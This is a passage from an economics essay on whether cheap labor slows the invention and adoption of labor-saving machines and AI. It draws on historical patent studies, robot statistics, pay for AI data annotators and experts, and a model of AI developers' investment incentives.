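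Other workers replaced the immigrants that cities lost. For every 1.5 immigrants per 100 residents that an urban area lost, about 2.6 other people moved in. Around a quarter of them came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, which the quotas did not cover, and most of the rest came from elsewhere in the United States. Urban factories therefore had no lasting labor shortage to respond to. A policy meant to make labor scarce may not increase automation if employers can recruit elsewhere.

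Abramitzky and colleagues found that US-born workers did not earn more in the places that lost the most immigrants. Their income data are weak, however, because the census did not ask about income until 1940. They estimated income from each man's occupation, age and state, so a raise for a factory's machinists would not change the estimate. To check whether the affected places were already on a different path, they tested an imaginary border closure around 1900 and found no similar effects.

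These cases fairly consistently suggest that cheap labor delays adoption where a suitable machine is already on sale. Employers who lose their workers then buy the machine, either quickly, as the tomato growers did, or gradually, as in the Mississippi Delta. Where no machine exists, production shrinks or moves, at least for some years. Whether employers could mechanize depended on what somebody else had already invented, which doesn't fit the simple idea that they innovate once they can't get cheap workers.

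### What comparisons between places can't show

All of these studies estimate a gap between places with more workers and places with fewer, but the same gap can occur with very different national effects. Suppose plants in 100 equal-sized cities use an average of 6 automation technologies, and immigrants arrive in 20 of those cities. If plants in those 20 cities drop to 5.5 and nothing changes elsewhere, the national average falls by 0.1. But suppose lower sales also lead equipment makers to develop fewer new models, so that plants in every city use 0.3 fewer technologies. The average is then 5.2 in the 20 cities and 5.7 in the others, and the national average falls by 0.4. The gap between the two groups of cities is 0.5 in both cases.

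Workers and production can also move. If a city replaces its lost immigrants with people from farm towns, the shortage moves to those towns, and a study that treats them as unaffected will misjudge the size of the effect. Hornbeck and Naidu checked for this by comparing counties next to the flooded area with counties 100 kilometers away, and found little difference. That is reassuring for a flood, which affected a small part of the cotton market, but a nationwide border closure changes conditions everywhere and leaves researchers no unaffected area for comparison.

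Local shocks are also usually too small to affect what inventors do. A company deciding whether to develop a cotton picker would look at the whole cotton industry, and Hornbeck and Naidu thought the flood was probably too small to prompt any labor-saving inventions. The end of the Bracero program removed many more workers, enough for the economist Shmuel San to look for an effect on patents.

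## 2018 to 2025: Whether labor costs change what is invented

Patents are the best record of what inventors were working on when labor became scarce. Each one describes a new device or method and gives its application date. Patents miss inventions that people keep secret, and many patented machines are never sold. But researchers can count patents by field and year to see whether inventors shifted toward inventions for work that had become expensive.

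### Harvesting machines after 1964

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San 2021; journal version 2023) examines how invention changed after the end of the Bracero program, which removed about 11 percent of seasonal farm workers in the United States almost at once. San studied sixteen crops. In 1964, foreign workers did 55 percent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 percent on tobacco. Because most braceros harvested crops, San took US patents on harvesting and mowing and assigned each to the first of the sixteen crops mentioned in its full text. This produced 2,563 patents from 1948 to 1985.

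San's model multiplies three things to predict the number of patents for a crop in a given year. One is the crop's usual level and another is the general level of patenting that year. From 1965 on, there is also a factor that depends on how much the crop had relied on foreign workers:

*e*<sup>3.26 × foreign share</sup>

The estimate of 3.26 means that each extra percentage point of foreign labor before 1965 led to about 3.3 percent more patents afterward. A crop 10 points more exposed than another gained 39 percent relative to it. Lettuce and tobacco were 53 points apart, so the formula puts the relative gain for lettuce at between five and six times, though few crops were that exposed and the number depends heavily on the formula. The average crop had about four harvesting patents a year before 1965. If it relied on foreign workers by 16 points more, a typical difference between crops,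 it gained about three more a year.

Before 1965, patents for the more exposed crops followed the same path as patents for the others. A gap opened right after the program ended, peaked three to four years later and lasted at least 15 to 20 years. San infers that some inventors already had nearly ready machines, because the gap opened so quickly, and that the shortage mostly led to new inventions, because the gap lasted so long.

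The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only sixteen crops, and in about a quarter of cases a crop had no patents in a given year. Weighting patents by how often later patents cite them, a rough measure of quality, lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent. A simpler regression that leaves out the years without patents gives 1.5 percent. Because invention might have sped up anyway for crops with many Mexican workers, San also used two instrumental variables, the distance of a crop's growers from Mexico and the number of people of Mexican origin living in their counties in 1940. These give estimates between 3.0 and 4.9 percent.

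The inventors seem to have aimed at the work that took the most labor. San sorted patents using a California report that listed the hours each task took for each crop, because searching for words about saving labor would have missed relevant patents. For example, a 1973 patent for a grape harvester, a machine that plainly replaces pickers, contains none of the words "labor", "work", "job" or "replace".

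| Type of work | Share of labor hours | Change in patents per point of foreign labor |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% |
| Cultivating, including pruning and irrigation | 26% | +0.9% |
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5% (indistinguishable from zero) |

Acemoglu's theory predicts this if harvesting machines are strongly labor-saving. But most braceros worked in the harvest, so the shortage was also worst there. The larger response may reflect a larger shock rather than a difference between kinds of technology, and San allows for this reading.

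A patent can also take years to become a machine that growers will buy. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers of the sixteen crops, yet the shortage did not quickly lead to a lettuce harvester. San suggests that new inventions help explain why farm wages didn't rise after 1964, but inventions that took years to reach the fields can hardly explain why wages stayed flat at first. Machines already on sale and smaller harvests explain that better.

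Landowners lost despite the inventions. San measured farmland values per acre by county from 1950 to 1982. In states that had used braceros, land values in counties that grew the more exposed crops fell after 1964 relative to other counties and did not recover. No such gap opened in the other states. As after the Mississippi flood, land prices provide no evidence that cheap labor had kept farmers from more profitable methods. San notes that others may have gained, for instance through cheaper food or ideas that inventors used elsewhere, but did not measure this.

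### Automation patents and wages in 41 countries

San measured how many workers left, not what labor cost. Hémous and Olsen, who had earlier modeled how rising wages make automation profitable, worked with two co-authors to test the effect of wages directly. Their main result, in *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), is that a 1 percent rise in low-skilled workers' wages leads to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) explain the method at length in a manuscript of the same paper.

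A single patent may not mention what its machine is for, a problem San also met with the grape harvester, so the four economists identified automation patents by classifying whole categories of technology. They used the detailed codes that patent offices give every patent, such as one for the controls of manipulators. They searched about 268,000 European patent applications on machinery for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", and calculated how often the terms appeared in each category. If more than 48 percent of the patents in a category contained at least one term, which was true of the top 5 percent of categories, they counted every patent in that category worldwide as automation. They probably misclassified some individual patents, but the method doesn't depend on the wording of any single one.

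As a check, they traced the patents to the American industries that use the machines. Between 1980 and 1998, industries whose machinery patents included more automation had larger declines in routine work and in the share of income going to workers. The patents therefore seem to cover machines that replace people.

The next problem was to find wages that vary from one inventing firm to another. Companies such as Siemens sell machines in many countries, so what matters to them is what their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues gave each firm its own average wage, weighted by country:

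*w*<sub>firm</sub> = the sum over countries of (*κ* × *w*<sub>country</sub>)

The weight *κ* depends on where the firm sought patents between 1971 and 1994, since a firm rarely pays for protection in a country where it doesn't expect to sell. Larger economies get somewhat more weight.

Suppose two German firms sell machines, and Italy has a weight of 0.4 in the average wage for one firm's customers and 0.1 for the other's. If wages start out equal everywhere and Italian wages rise by 5 percent, the average rises by 2 percent for the first firm's customers and 0.5 percent for the second's. With an elasticity of 3, the first firm should file about 4.5 percent more automation patents than the second. Comparing two firms from the same country removes the effects of events in Germany, such as a tax reform that affected both wages and research.

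The sample is 3,236 firms that together filed more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions whose owners sought protection in at least two countries. The table shows the range of elasticities across different sets of controls, with patents measured two years after wages.

| | Low-skill wages | High-skill wages |
|---|---|---|
| Automation patents, customers in all countries | 2.2 to 3.6 | −2.8 to −1.6 |
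| Automation patents, foreign customers only | 4.2 to 5.3 | −4.5 to −2.9 |
| Other machinery patents, customers in all countries | 0.3 to 1.7 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Other machinery patents, foreign customers only | 1.1 to 1.7 | −1.5 to −0.6 |

When wages changed, the same firms changed their automation work but did not clearly change their other machinery work. A national boom that raised both wages and demand for machines would not easily explain this, because it should raise demand for machines of every kind. Hémous and colleagues also gave each country the wage history of a randomly chosen country, repeated this 4,000 times, and compared the results with the real ones. In eight of the nine versions of the estimate, chance would produce an effect as large as the real one less than 10 percent of the time. Wages more than two years in the future had no effect on patents, so the firms' patenting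 was not already diverging before wages changed.

Higher pay for skilled workers reduced automation patents, probably because those workers program and maintain the machines. Low wages therefore discourage this kind of automation when they go to machine operators but encourage it when they go to engineers. The pattern may differ for general AI, which can do some of engineers' work. The patents cover machinery and end in 2011, and Hémous and colleagues leave open how far rising pay for skilled workers explains the development of AI.

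### Minimum wages and the Hartz reforms

Wages in the main test changed for many reasons, so Hémous and colleagues also looked at changes that governments made. They replaced low-skill wages with minimum wages in 22 countries and found elasticities between 1.4 and 2.6. The estimates are less precise for foreign customers than for customers in all countries. A smaller effect is to be expected because many factory workers earn more than the minimum.

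The other test examined a shift toward cheaper labor. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms loosened the rules on temporary work, subsidized wages for people who had trouble finding jobs, and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed. Afterward, low-skill labor costs in Germany stopped rising while high-skill costs kept going up. The reforms may have affected German firms in many ways, so Hémous and colleagues excluded those firms and tested whether foreign firms that sold more in Germany cut back on automation research.

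From 1999 to 2004, foreign firms with more German business increased their automation patents slightly relative to other firms. The trend reversed between 2005 and 2009. By 2010, firms with a German weight of 0.1 had increased their automation patents by about 27 percent less than firms with no German business. The gap also appears when automation patents are compared with the same firms' other machinery patents. It began to close after 2010, which suggests that the effect was temporary, though the recession of 2008 and 2009 makes these years hard to interpret.

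The drop in patents looks too large to come from wages alone. Hémous and colleagues considered it in line with their main results, because low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3 percent relative to high-skill pay, compared with other countries, and an elasticity of 2.5 implies a 31 percent fall in patents. But that calculation fits a firm that sells only in Germany. A firm that has a weight of 0.1 on Germany is exposed to about a tenth of the change, so the same elasticity predicts about 3 percent fewer patents. The reforms also made workers easier to find, which would have lowered labor costs by more than the wage figures reflect, but this is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference between the predicted and observed drops. The Hartz test is therefore good evidence that cheaper labor discouraged automation research, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

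### Ageing workforces, assigned immigrants and Swedish emigrants

Hémous and colleagues summarize several other studies that point the same way. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries by how fast their populations were ageing. Ageing leaves fewer people of the usual age for factory work. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots and filed more patents on robots and computer-controlled machine tools. From these results and Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures on how ageing affects blue-collar pay in different parts of the United States, Hémous and colleagues calculated an elasticity of about 1.5 for invention and 3.9 for adoption. They warn that these numbers are rough, because the calculation combines wages from American regions with inventions from whole countries, and because ageing countries may differ from younger ones in other relevant ways, such as how many cars and electronics they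 make.

Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler used a German settlement policy under which immigrants did not simply choose the places with the best jobs. This avoids much of the usual problem that workers move toward growing industries. They found that an increase in the supply of workers discouraged automation inventions in the local labor market. But a region is a small part of the market for most machines. Local inventors may respond to local labor because they work closely with nearby factories, and inventors who sell worldwide might respond much less.

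Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz found that Swedish municipalities more exposed to the nineteenth-century emigration to the United States went on to innovate more. They did not separate automation from other inventions, so their result is closer than the others to a finding about the total amount of invention in a place. However, it is harder to attribute to scarce labor, because emigrants may have sent home money or news of American machines, and either could have helped inventors without any change in wages.

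In a study close to Vance's complaint about factories abroad, Bena and Simintzi found that after a 1999 trade agreement between the United States and China, American firms with better access to Chinese workers reduced the share of their innovations that concerned production processes. This suggests that cheap foreign labor can reduce firms' efforts to improve how they make things. But a process innovation may save materials instead of labor, and the share can also fall because a firm designs more new products. A firm that goes from 50 process and 50 product innovations to 50 and 75 has a lower process share, even though it innovates more.

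### China's robots

China seems to contradict all of this. Its factory workers earn less than those in rich countries, yet it buys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, gives the newest counts in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
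| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China's share of world robot installations was 59 percent. According to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), Chinese factories had 2,027,000 robots in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier.

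Much of this reflects the size of China's workforce. The Robot Report lists 1,220 robots per 10,000 factory workers in South Korea, 449 in Germany, 446 in Japan and 166 in China. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's stock of robots at about 4.5 times Japan's, which implies that Japan has nearly half a million. Together, these figures imply about 120 million factory workers in China and 10 million in Japan. On that basis, China installed about 29 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2025, and Japan installed about 36 in a bad year for robot sales there. The size of China's factory workforce is uncertain, so the densities are less reliable than the robot counts. But high-wage countries still use more robots per worker, as the break-even wage would predict.

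Wages also seem to matter inside China. Hémous and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fan, Hu and Tang, which found that minimum wage increases led Chinese firms to adopt industrial robots. Even in a country where labor is cheap by world standards, a small rise in pay can make a robot worth buying for some firms.

Government policy is the other common explanation. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits the country's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. A subsidy would work by lowering the break-even wage, which was $16 for the small firm in the earlier example. If the government paid half the machine's fixed cost, that wage would fall to $11, and the firm would buy the machine even if it paid its workers only $12. However, the federation represents robot makers, and Heffner was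 giving her judgment rather than a measured effect. Measuring how much the strategy added would require comparing Chinese firms or provinces that received support with similar ones that did not. The federation also expects labor shortages to drive Chinese demand for robots in the coming years, which fits the usual argument that cheap labor reduces demand for machines.

China also illustrates the market-size effect. A company that designs a welding robot earns more from it if there are many factories to sell to, and China's factory workers outnumber the entire population of any rich country except the United States and Japan. Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, or 55 percent of the market. Low wages reduce what a factory gains from each robot and may slow adoption, but a large country can still have enough buyers to pay for research, so low wages there do not have to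 discourage invention.

### More inventions or different ones

The patent studies leave open whether labor scarcity adds inventions or only moves inventors from one crop to another, because all of them compare one crop, firm or region with another. Engineers who switch from lettuce machines to tomato machines can create the same gap in patents between the two crops as additional inventions would. San's formula also contains a term for each year, which absorbs anything that raised or lowered patenting for every crop alike.

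Based on San's averages, there were roughly 65 harvesting patents a year for the sixteen crops before 1965 and 69 a year after. By the same kind of calculation, all other U.S. patents, including those of foreign owners, rose from about 46,000 to 67,000 a year, or 45 percent. Losing the braceros therefore did not set off a general boom in harvesting inventions. It may still have prevented a decline, since nobody can observe how many patents there would have been had the braceros stayed.

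Patents for other crops also appear to have fallen. San estimates that patents for the half of the crops with more foreign workers rose 152 percent relative to the other half. If patents for the less exposed half had held steady, a total increase of only 7 percent would mean that the exposed half started with about 5 percent of all the patents, which is unlikely for a group that includes tomatoes and citrus. Some inventors may have switched from the less exposed crops to the others. Another possible explanation is that patents for one large crop had already peaked. The mechanical cotton picker, for example, was spreading before the program ended, and a natural decline in cotton patents afterward would make the crops that lost braceros look better by comparison. San's chart slightly supports the second explanation, because patents for the six least exposed crops show almost no change on average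 when each crop is measured against its own past.

Hémous and colleagues can say more about switching because they also observed the same firms' other inventions. They found no sign that other machinery patents fell when wages rose, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Suppose a firm files 100 machinery patents, 10 of them for automation. If the elasticity is 3, a 10 percent wage rise adds 3 automation patents. Losing 3 of the other 90 would cancel that gain, and this would require an elasticity of only about −0.33. In eight of the nine versions of the estimate, the margin of error includes a fall that large. The firms might also have hired engineers away from companies outside the sample, or moved them from products other than machinery.

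A 2016 study by Aghion and others, on which Hémous and colleagues built their method, found that when fuel prices rose, carmakers did more research on clean technology and less on dirty technology. Fuel prices are not wages, but this is the mechanism Hicks described, in which a more expensive input redirects research. Higher fuel prices raised total research only if the increase in clean research was larger than the decrease in dirty research.

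There is good evidence that cheap low-skilled labor slows the invention of machines that would replace it. The evidence comes from farms and factories, and covers both workers leaving and workers becoming cheaper. Vance is therefore right about those machines. For technology as a whole, the evidence fits Caplan's claim, that inventors turn to other problems, at least as well as it fits Vance's claim that they invent less.

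Redirection can still affect the pace if some inventions lead to more new ideas than others. Hémous and colleagues found that firms file more automation patents when their inventors work in countries that already have more knowledge of automation. They simulated a permanent 10 percent cut in the pay gap between high- and low-skilled workers everywhere. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points between 1997 and 2011, and more than half of the rise came from inventors building on earlier inventions. The simulation leaves out the effect of the new machines on wages, so it is not a forecast.

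This could support Acemoglu's model in which scarce labor permanently speeds up growth, which requires automation research to lead to more further innovation than other research does. But other machinery also benefits from earlier knowledge. Knowledge spreads more strongly in automation when the estimates compare firms from the same country, and more strongly in other machinery when they don't. In AlphaGalileo's summary of the research, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, Hémous says that labor policies shape incentives to automate and also affect "long-term economic dynamics such as economic growth". The patents support his claim about incentives, but the effect on growth depends on what the engineers would otherwise have invented and how much other people would have learned from it.

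## 2009 to 2026: Low-paid workers who help to build AI

In the studies of farms and factories, workers compete with machines. Workers also help to build general AI by writing, labeling and checking much of the data that companies train models on. Cheap labor therefore lowers both the cost of building AI and the reward for it. Which effect is larger depends mostly on where the low-paid workers and the customers are.

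Suppose a company spends $100 million on annotators, the people who label and grade training data, and $900 million on computing and other costs. It expects revenue of $2 billion, and its prices are proportional to the wages of the people its software replaces. If wages halve everywhere, revenue falls to $1 billion and costs fall to $950 million, so profit drops from $1 billion to $50 million. But if wages halve only in the country where the annotators live, and that country provides 2 percent of revenue, the company loses $20 million in sales and saves $50 million on annotation, so low wages there make the software more attractive to build.

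### Labeling pictures and ranking answers

The best-known early example is ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented in 2009. They collected pictures from the internet and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to mark the ones that showed a given object, such as a particular breed of dog. Several people checked each picture, and about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. Li has estimated that one person working nonstop would have needed about 19 years to check the pictures.

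Labeling the images in ImageNet comes to about 167,000 hours of work. That would cost roughly $330,000 at $2 an hour (an invented wage) and about $3.3 million at $20 an hour, which is a lot for a university research group. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet beat rival methods so clearly that many researchers switched to neural networks, the approach behind today's general AI. Cheap labor probably sped up AI in this case, though nobody can say how much later a more expensive ImageNet would have appeared.

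A chatbot starts as a language model that learns to predict text people have already written. Annotators then write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and annotators rank them. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the company adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for the version of this method it described in 2022. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size, so a modest amount of human work had improved the answers more than a large amount of extra computing.

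Some of the people who did such work earned very little. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan employees of Sama, an outsourcing firm, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Doubling those wages would have raised the price by at most 16 percent. The Washington Post found in 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, and that many earned less than the regional minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day.

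Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyan data workers as still underpaid and reports on the Data Labelers Association, which they formed to fight back. Low pay also exists in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training among the complaints of American data workers. Unpaid hours mean that the hourly rate overstates what people earn.

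### Experts who write and grade tasks

As models improved, AI companies needed people who could tell a good legal argument from a bad one, and those people cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. Experts write realistic tasks, set the criteria for a good answer and grade the model's work.

Advertised pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job-tracking page, put the median at $50 an hour and typical pay at $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, reports that in law, medicine and finance the data company Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and a rival, Volga Partners, advertised $24. Companies chose to publish these rates, so the figures probably leave out much of the worst-paid work. Only 18 percent of the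 jobs were open to people anywhere in the world, which limits how far companies can fill them with low-paid workers abroad.

The best figures on spending come from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The news site The Information obtained a Mercor financial document, and 茄子 (2026) reports the main numbers in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier. About 91 percent of it came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

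Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in its network get paid to train AI. Most of them can't be doing much work, because two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or $82 each for six months. At $50 an hour, that would pay about 8,000 people to work full time for those six months.

Skilled workers can be cheap to hire too, at least compared with what they would earn in a stronger job market. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs. If AI is part of the reason they are looking for work, it is also making AI trainers easier to hire.

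### Filming manual work for robots

Robot makers need recordings of hands doing tasks such as folding clothes or lacing shoes. The internet holds trillions of words but few such recordings, so companies pay people to wear cameras while they work. Much of this filming happens in India. *时薪多1块8，工人亲手教AI抢自己饭碗* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a 43-year-old woman who sorts plastic at a recycling station near New Delhi with an iPhone strapped to her head. She earns an extra 150 rupees (less than two dollars) an hour for wearing it.

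The startup Build AI has put head-mounted devices on 14,000 factory workers and collected more than a million hours of video. Its founder moved the whole team from San Francisco to Bangalore. Raw video sells for $7 an hour or more, and video with detailed labels, such as which hand holds the knife, sells for $15 to $30. The founder of Awign, an Indian company that sells such recordings, says the same data would cost at least three times as much in the United States. On that estimate, a million hours of raw video would cost at least $7 million in India and $21 million in the United States.

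Price may not be the only reason to film workers in India. The country has a very large number of manual workers, and some of them do by hand what machines do in richer countries, so there is more manual work to film.

These recordings are a clear example of cheap labor in one place helping to build machines for another. A shoe factory worker in the same article earns 19,400 rupees a month, roughly $200, plus 300 rupees a day for wearing the camera. A robot that replaced him would save his employer about $2,500 a year, which is probably not enough to pay for it. The same robot could save an American employer many times that. Many of the people filmed do not know what the video is for, and the consent forms are often only a few lines long. If these workers knew and could bargain, some of the price advantage might disappear.

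### What the text would cost if its authors were paid

The largest human contribution to language models is the text they learn from, and model makers get most of it free. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write it again. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

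They compared this with the cost of training 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, counting chips, energy and, for a few models, engineers' pay. The text would have cost at least 10 times as much as training for every model, and between 10 and 1,000 times as much for most. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4, and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. Three of ten companies that had trained large models would have owed more than their annual revenue.

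The wage assumption is deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its 15th edition cost about $32 million before printing. But the estimate doesn't reliably show what companies would pay if the law required them to pay. People would have written most of this text anyway, so many might accept far less than the cost of writing it again. Kandpal and Raffel also count every word equally, and a company that had to pay would buy less text and choose it more carefully.

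In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Kandpal and Raffel's method values a 70,000-word novel at $150. The settlement is not a market price either, because it covered pirated copies rather than training as such.

The text used to train models is the largest labor input to general AI. As long as that text is free, writers' wages don't affect its cost. If companies had to pay anything close to the cost of having it written again, the cost of building a model would depend more on wages than on chips, and cheap labor would matter a great deal.

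### If annotators' pay doubled

In June 2026 Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. If 91 percent of that came from model developers and two-thirds went to contractors, the developers were paying Mercor's experts about $1.2 billion a year. Doubling the experts' pay would cost the developers another $1.2 billion a year, spread over several companies.

Suppose one leading company accounts for a third of that sum, or $400 million, and spends another $400 million on experts from other suppliers. Suppose also that it spends $10 billion a year on developing models, including computing, staff and experiments. The $10 billion is a round number, and the companies that spend most on computing may spend far more.

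| Whose pay doubles | Pay now, per year | Added to a $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full-time annotators on $2 an hour | $4 million | 0.04% |
| Experts hired through Mercor | $400 million | 4% |
| Experts hired through Mercor and its rivals | $800 million | 8% |

Low wages in Kenya or the Philippines now make almost no difference to whether a company can afford a leading model, while experts' rates make a noticeable difference. The percentages would be much higher if the budget covered only the final training run. For example, an extra $400 million of expert pay would add 40 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. But that exaggerates the effect, because a year of expert work usually serves several models.

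If annotation cost more, companies would also have more reason to develop ways to replace it, as Hicks predicted for any costly input. They already use AI models to grade some answers, and they train agents in simulated software where a program checks whether the task is done. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some cases, and Mercor itself has bought Deeptune, which builds them. Cheap annotators may therefore slow the automation of annotation while making the current generation of models cheaper.

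### Engineers and the visa fee

AI developers spend much more on researchers and engineers than on low-wage annotators. Cottier and colleagues, whose 2024 study supplied Kandpal and Raffel's training costs, estimated that research staff, including the value of their company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a few leading models such as GPT-4. Lower salaries could therefore give a country a real advantage. In early 2025 Chinese media found DeepSeek advertising research jobs at up to 1.54 million yuan a year, about $210,000, while Anthropic advertised some comparable jobs in the United States at $315,000 to $560,000. These salaries exclude shares, which widen American companies' lead in pay. But the best researchers can move abroad, so companies in a country with low average pay may still have to pay them close to international rates.

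American immigration policy, by contrast, pushes up the cost of skilled labor. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners for several years. Employers normally pay $2,000 to $5,000 (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax, and an appeals court left that ruling in force in July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A second judge had ruled against the fee by 1 October (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*), but Trump has extended the order for a year. The original order generally exempted foreign students already in the United States, who receive many of the new visas. A separate proposal, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for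 every petition that counts toward the annual limit on these visas.

The fee would raise the cost of people whose work AI can do by a much larger proportion than the cost of people who build AI. Spread over three years, $100,000 is about $33,000 a year, which adds 7 percent to the cost of an AI researcher who costs $500,000 a year and 33 percent to the cost of a programmer who costs $100,000. Since the programmer's work is closer to what current models can do, the fee should increase demand for AI more than it raises the cost of developing it. However, that assumes employers are choosing between a visa and software. Some large users of the program, including Alphabet, Google's parent company, have moved to expand in India, where programmers generally cost much less than in the United States. For those jobs, the fee, which was meant to reduce reliance on lower-paid foreign workers, could make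 the labor that AI competes with cheaper.

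## 2020 to 2026: What labor costs mean for spending on the most capable models

A company that designed a tomato harvester in the 1960s could sell it only to tomato growers, so its income depended on what those growers paid their pickers. The developer of a general AI model can sell it to many trades in many countries, so wages in any one trade or country have little effect on what the developer can hope to earn.

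General AI also shifts much of the fixed cost from the customer to the developer. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, written with Damian Saccocio, Thompson (2026) contrasts custom computer vision systems, which are worth the expense only for large firms, with general models, which developers sell by the token (a word or part of a word). A general model costs far less to start using, so even a small bakery can buy a few dollars' worth. This lets developers earn money from small employers that makers of specialized machines could not serve at a profit.

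### The developer's investment rule

The developer's decision resembles the adoption arithmetic for a single firm, except that it adds up every kind of work in every country. Training a model pays if

*φ* × the sum over tasks and countries of (*w* − *r*) × *h* > *F*

Here *w* is what an hour of human work costs the customer, and *r* is the cost of getting the same work from the model, including the time people spend checking it. Customers hand over *h* hours of work during the model's life, and training costs *F*, including the research behind it. The sum covers only the cases where *w* is larger than *r*, because otherwise customers have no reason to buy. The developer keeps a share *φ* of the savings as profit, and customers keep the rest. If rival models are nearly as good, *φ* is small.

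In this invented example, training costs $3 billion and the developer captures 20 percent of the savings.

| Work | Human cost per hour | Model cost per hour | Hours (millions) | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American programming | $60 | $5 | 200 | $11.0 billion |
| American customer service | $25 | $5 | 300 | $6.0 billion |
| Indian programming | $12 | $5 | 200 | $1.4 billion |
| Indian customer service | $4 | $5 | 500 | none |

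The savings come to $18.4 billion and the developer's share to $3.68 billion, so the developer trains the model. It still does so if Indian wages halve, which reduces its share to $3.44 billion, or if American programmers' pay falls by 20 percent, which reduces its share to $3.2 billion. If both happen, its share falls to $2.96 billion and it cancels the model.

Halving the Indian wage removes 86 percent of the savings from using the model instead of Indian programmers, because the wage was already close to the model's cost. If the model cost $1 an hour to run, the same wage cut would remove only 55 percent. Cheaper computing therefore makes an AI developer's income less sensitive to low wages.

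### The world's wage bill

The total the world pays for work is a rough measure of the largest possible market for general AI. Economists estimate it by multiplying each country's GDP by labor's share of it. That share includes wages, benefits, employers' social contributions and what the self-employed earn by working (Our World in Data, *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, 2026). A farmer who works alone has no payroll to cut, and self-employment is more common in poor countries, so the measure overstates the market there.

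High-income countries produced $71.3 trillion of output in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for High Income Countries*. The rest of the world produced $39.4 trillion (*Gross Domestic Product for Low and Middle Income Countries*). Of that, lower-middle-income countries produced $7.9 trillion (*Gross Domestic Product for Lower Middle Income Countries*) and low-income countries $0.5 trillion (*Gross Domestic Product for Low Income Countries*), which leaves $31.0 trillion for upper-middle-income countries. These figures use market exchange rates, which are appropriate here because developers buy most of their chips in dollars.

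*Falling Shares of Labour Income* (Chandrasekhar and Ghosh) reports International Labour Organization estimates of labor's share of income in 2024: 55.4 percent in high-income countries and 38 to 39 percent in low-income ones. The table uses an assumed share of 50 percent for both middle-income groups.

| Income group | GDP, 2024 | Labor's share | Wage bill | Share of world wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
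| High | $71.3 trillion | 55.4% | $39.5 trillion | 67% |
| Upper-middle, including China | $31.0 trillion | 50% (assumed) | $15.5 trillion | 26% |
| Lower-middle, including India | $7.9 trillion | 50% (assumed) | $4.0 trillion | 7% |
| Low | $0.5 trillion | 38.5% | $0.2 trillion | 0.3% |
| World | $110.7 trillion | 53% | $59.2 trillion | 100% |

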